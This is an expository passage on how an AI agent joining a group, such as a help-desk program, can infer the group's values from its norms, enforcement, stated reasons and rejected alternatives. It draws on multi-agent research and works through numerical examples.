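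*Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) links norms to values differently. A norm supports a value if its goal is to promote that value, and one norm can support several values. The method gives each value a number that reflects its rank, then adds up the numbers for all the values that a set of norms supports, so adding a norm that supports some value always raises the total. The second identity check would raise the total because it supports privacy, and the method would subtract nothing for the speed lost to the extra 40 seconds.

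A rule's purpose and its effects can suggest different values, as when an identity check drives confused callers away. A program needs to know the purpose to understand what the rule's makers valued, and the effects to judge whether the rule still serves that value.

These researchers are mostly interested in design, so they start with values and look for norms. A newcomer has to work from norms back to values, and several values can lead to the same norm. For example, the desk may check identities to protect callers' privacy or to save the company from fraud. The table shows how further norms could help distinguish between these explanations.

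| Norm at the help desk | If the aim is privacy | If the aim is preventing fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Check every caller's identity twice | Helps | Helps |
| Discuss an account only with its holder | Helps | Helps |
| Delete recordings of calls after a week | Helps | Hinders, because recordings are evidence |

The program can't learn which aim the first two norms serve by watching staff follow either of them, no matter how often it does so. Checking the rule on recordings once would be more useful. If the desk has no such rule, the program could ask a colleague whether one would be a good idea.

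An agent can also learn from the alternatives the desk turned down. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) defines how much better one norm serves a value than another by comparing how far each leads to preferred states. Suppose that ringing callers back on their registered number would protect privacy better than a second check but would take three minutes longer. If the manager considered this and rejected it, she presumably values privacy, but not enough to give up three minutes per call. The agent can't infer anything from the absence of callbacks if nobody ever thought of them.

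A set of norms need not express a single ranking of values. Montes and colleagues expect agents to settle on norms through voting, argument and negotiation, and accept that the result may conflict with some members' values. At the help desk, the sales department might have asked for the time limit and the lawyers for the identity checks. A program that looked for one set of weights behind both rules might find one that nobody at the company would recognise.

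### Rules that serve no important value

In their last experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three beginners together without any experienced agents. Each beginner tried out possible norms for a few steps at a time and took the others' behaviour as evidence of what the norms were. The beginners came to agree on norms that none of them had started with, and many of these had no useful function.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such norms "silly", Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' term for rules with no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Silly rules can still help to hold a system of norms together. If people enforce a trivial rule, a member can infer that they would probably enforce an important one too, without waiting for someone to commit a serious offence. Silly norms probably lasted in the orchard for a simpler reason. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan made their agents dislike breaking any norm they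 believed in, so a useless norm could last as long as a useful one. The researchers expect fewer silly norms among agents that think about which norms are worth following.

How often people enforce a norm depends not only on how much it matters but also on how often others break it and who is watching. Suppose the help desk's staff always let the phone ring twice before answering, and tease anyone who picks it up at once. The program might see this teasing every day, but a reprimand for a breach of privacy only once a year. If it judged a value's importance by the number of sanctions, it would conclude that waiting for the second ring matters more than privacy. In the simulated parks, too, punishers reacted to 25 per cent of littering but only 5 per cent of eating, and one observer noticed the norm against littering first for that reason.

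A better test is what people will give up to keep a rule. If staff answer on the first ring during power cuts but still check identities twice, the identity check probably serves something they care about more. The program could also ask what would go wrong if everyone ignored the rule. The program should still wait for the second ring, since colleagues may think it doesn't want to fit in if it doesn't. But it shouldn't record the custom as one of the desk's values, or follow it when someone's safety depends on a quick answer.

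### Reasons that mention values

Colleagues can save a newcomer much of this work by giving reasons for what they do. In *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) built agents that explain their actions in terms of values. In their example, Bella isn't wearing a mask at the office during a pandemic, because the risk of infection there is low and masks give her eczema. She knows that Alice also cares about health, so she mentions the low risk but not her eczema. Alice accepts this reason if she wouldn't wear a mask either, were the risk as low as Bella says.

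The researchers simulated 200 agents that met at homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital. Half cared only about health and the other half only about freedom. In one society, agents revealed everything about their situation. In another, they shared the rule behind their decision, and in a third they shared the rule but left out private facts unrelated to the values involved. Each simulation ran ten times for 30,000 steps.

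| | Reveal everything | Share the rule | Share what bears on values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reasons accepted | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Average payoff, including others' reactions (−3 to 3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Share of private information kept back | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The agents that chose their reasons by value therefore did somewhat better while revealing less, although the gain in acceptance is small. The paper gives the same two effect sizes for acceptance as for payoff, so one pair is probably a copying mistake.

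Tzeng and colleagues assume that agents can already tell what the others value, so their simulation doesn't show that value-based reasons help a newcomer to learn a group's values. But a newcomer could infer those values from the reasons it hears. Suppose three reactions without explanations have led the program at the help desk to assign a probability of 0.67 to the desk prizing speed. A colleague then explains the rebuke the program saw: "He nearly cut off a woman who depends on a ventilator." If staff would give such a reason with probability 0.6 at a desk that prizes care and 0.2 at one that prizes speed, the probability of speed falls to 0.40, and care becomes the more likely value.

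Choosing reasons to suit the listener makes them more effective but less reliable as evidence of the speaker's values. Bella chose a reason that would appeal to Alice, and someone who heard only that reason might not guess that comfort was involved. If people at both kinds of desk would mention the woman's safety about equally often, say with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the explanation lowers the probability of speed only to 0.63. The program can get better evidence by comparing the reasons people give to different listeners. An employee is more likely to hold a value if he mentions it to the manager, to callers and to his friends.

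### Join, adapt, object or leave

Before joining, a newcomer can check how well the group's values match its own. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems*, propose a simple measure of how far one agent should trust another with a task. It is the number of values they share minus the number of the first agent's values that conflict with the second's. The measure could also serve as a rough guide to whether to join a group.

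Suppose a program values honesty, privacy, patience and independence, while a help desk values honesty, privacy, speed and low costs. If speed and low costs both conflict with patience, the program scores the desk at 2 − 1 = 1, because they share two values and one of the program's own values conflicts with the desk's. The desk scores the program at 2 − 2 = 0, because two of its own values conflict with the program's. The same match can look acceptable from one side and doubtful from the other. The measure also counts every value equally, so it can't show that patience is the one value the program's designers would refuse to give up.

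After joining, the program has to act before it is certain what the desk values. Speed is the more likely value, at 0.67, but the best choice also depends on how much damage each mistake would do. Suppose that careless work does 10 points of damage if the desk values care, and slow work does 3 if it values speed. The expected damage is then 0.33 × 10 = 3.3 from working fast and 0.67 × 3, or about 2, from working carefully. The program should work carefully for now, and ask a colleague if asking would do less than about 2 points of damage. Savarimuthu and colleagues mention that an agent could also break a suspected norm on purpose to see what happens. That may be tolerable when the norm concerns litter in a simulated park, but hardly when it protects callers' private details.

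Knowing what a group rewards is a separate matter from endorsing it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model keeps the two apart. If an action breaks a norm $\nu$, the agent's reward for it becomes

$$R'=R-P(\nu)\,C(\nu)$$

where $R$ is what the action is otherwise worth to the agent, $P(\nu)$ is how probable it thinks the norm is, and $C(\nu)$ is how much it minds breaking it. Suppose helping a confused caller for ten minutes is worth 5 to the program, and it is 90 per cent sure that the desk limits calls to three minutes. With $C$ at 2, staying on the line is worth 5 − 1.8 = 3.2, so it stays. With $C$ at 8, the result is 5 − 7.2 = −2.2, and it hangs up. It knows the norm equally well in both cases.

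Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave their learners a high $C$, and note that designers can often build machines to favour compliance. This works well when the norms are good and the program has identified them correctly. But two thirds of the norms their newcomer adopted were not real, and a program with a high $C$ will follow those as closely as the real ones. It would also adapt to a desk that rewards staff for misleading callers. Montes and colleagues avoid this by having people give the agent its values, which it then uses to judge the norms it meets. Such an agent could learn that the desk rewards speed and keep to the time limit on ordinary calls, but still break it for the woman on the ventilator.

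An agent that disagrees with a norm can also try to change it. Osman and d'Inverno distinguish arguing about what to do from arguing about the value system itself. The program might accept the desk's values but dispute a norm, telling the manager that the time limit leads to repeat calls and so doesn't even serve speed. Or it might challenge the ranking of values by arguing that speed should count for less. The manager may well welcome the first kind of argument and be much less happy with the second. The program may also have misunderstood the norm, so before objecting it should check that the norm exists and what it is for.

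Leaving makes sense if the conflict is serious and objections have failed, but Osman and d'Inverno recognise that some agents have to keep dealing with a group they disagree with. A help-desk program is usually in this position because the company decides where it works. At most, it can refuse a particular task, tell the person responsible and pass the caller to a human colleague. The company would have to decide in advance which tasks the program may refuse and who then takes the call.
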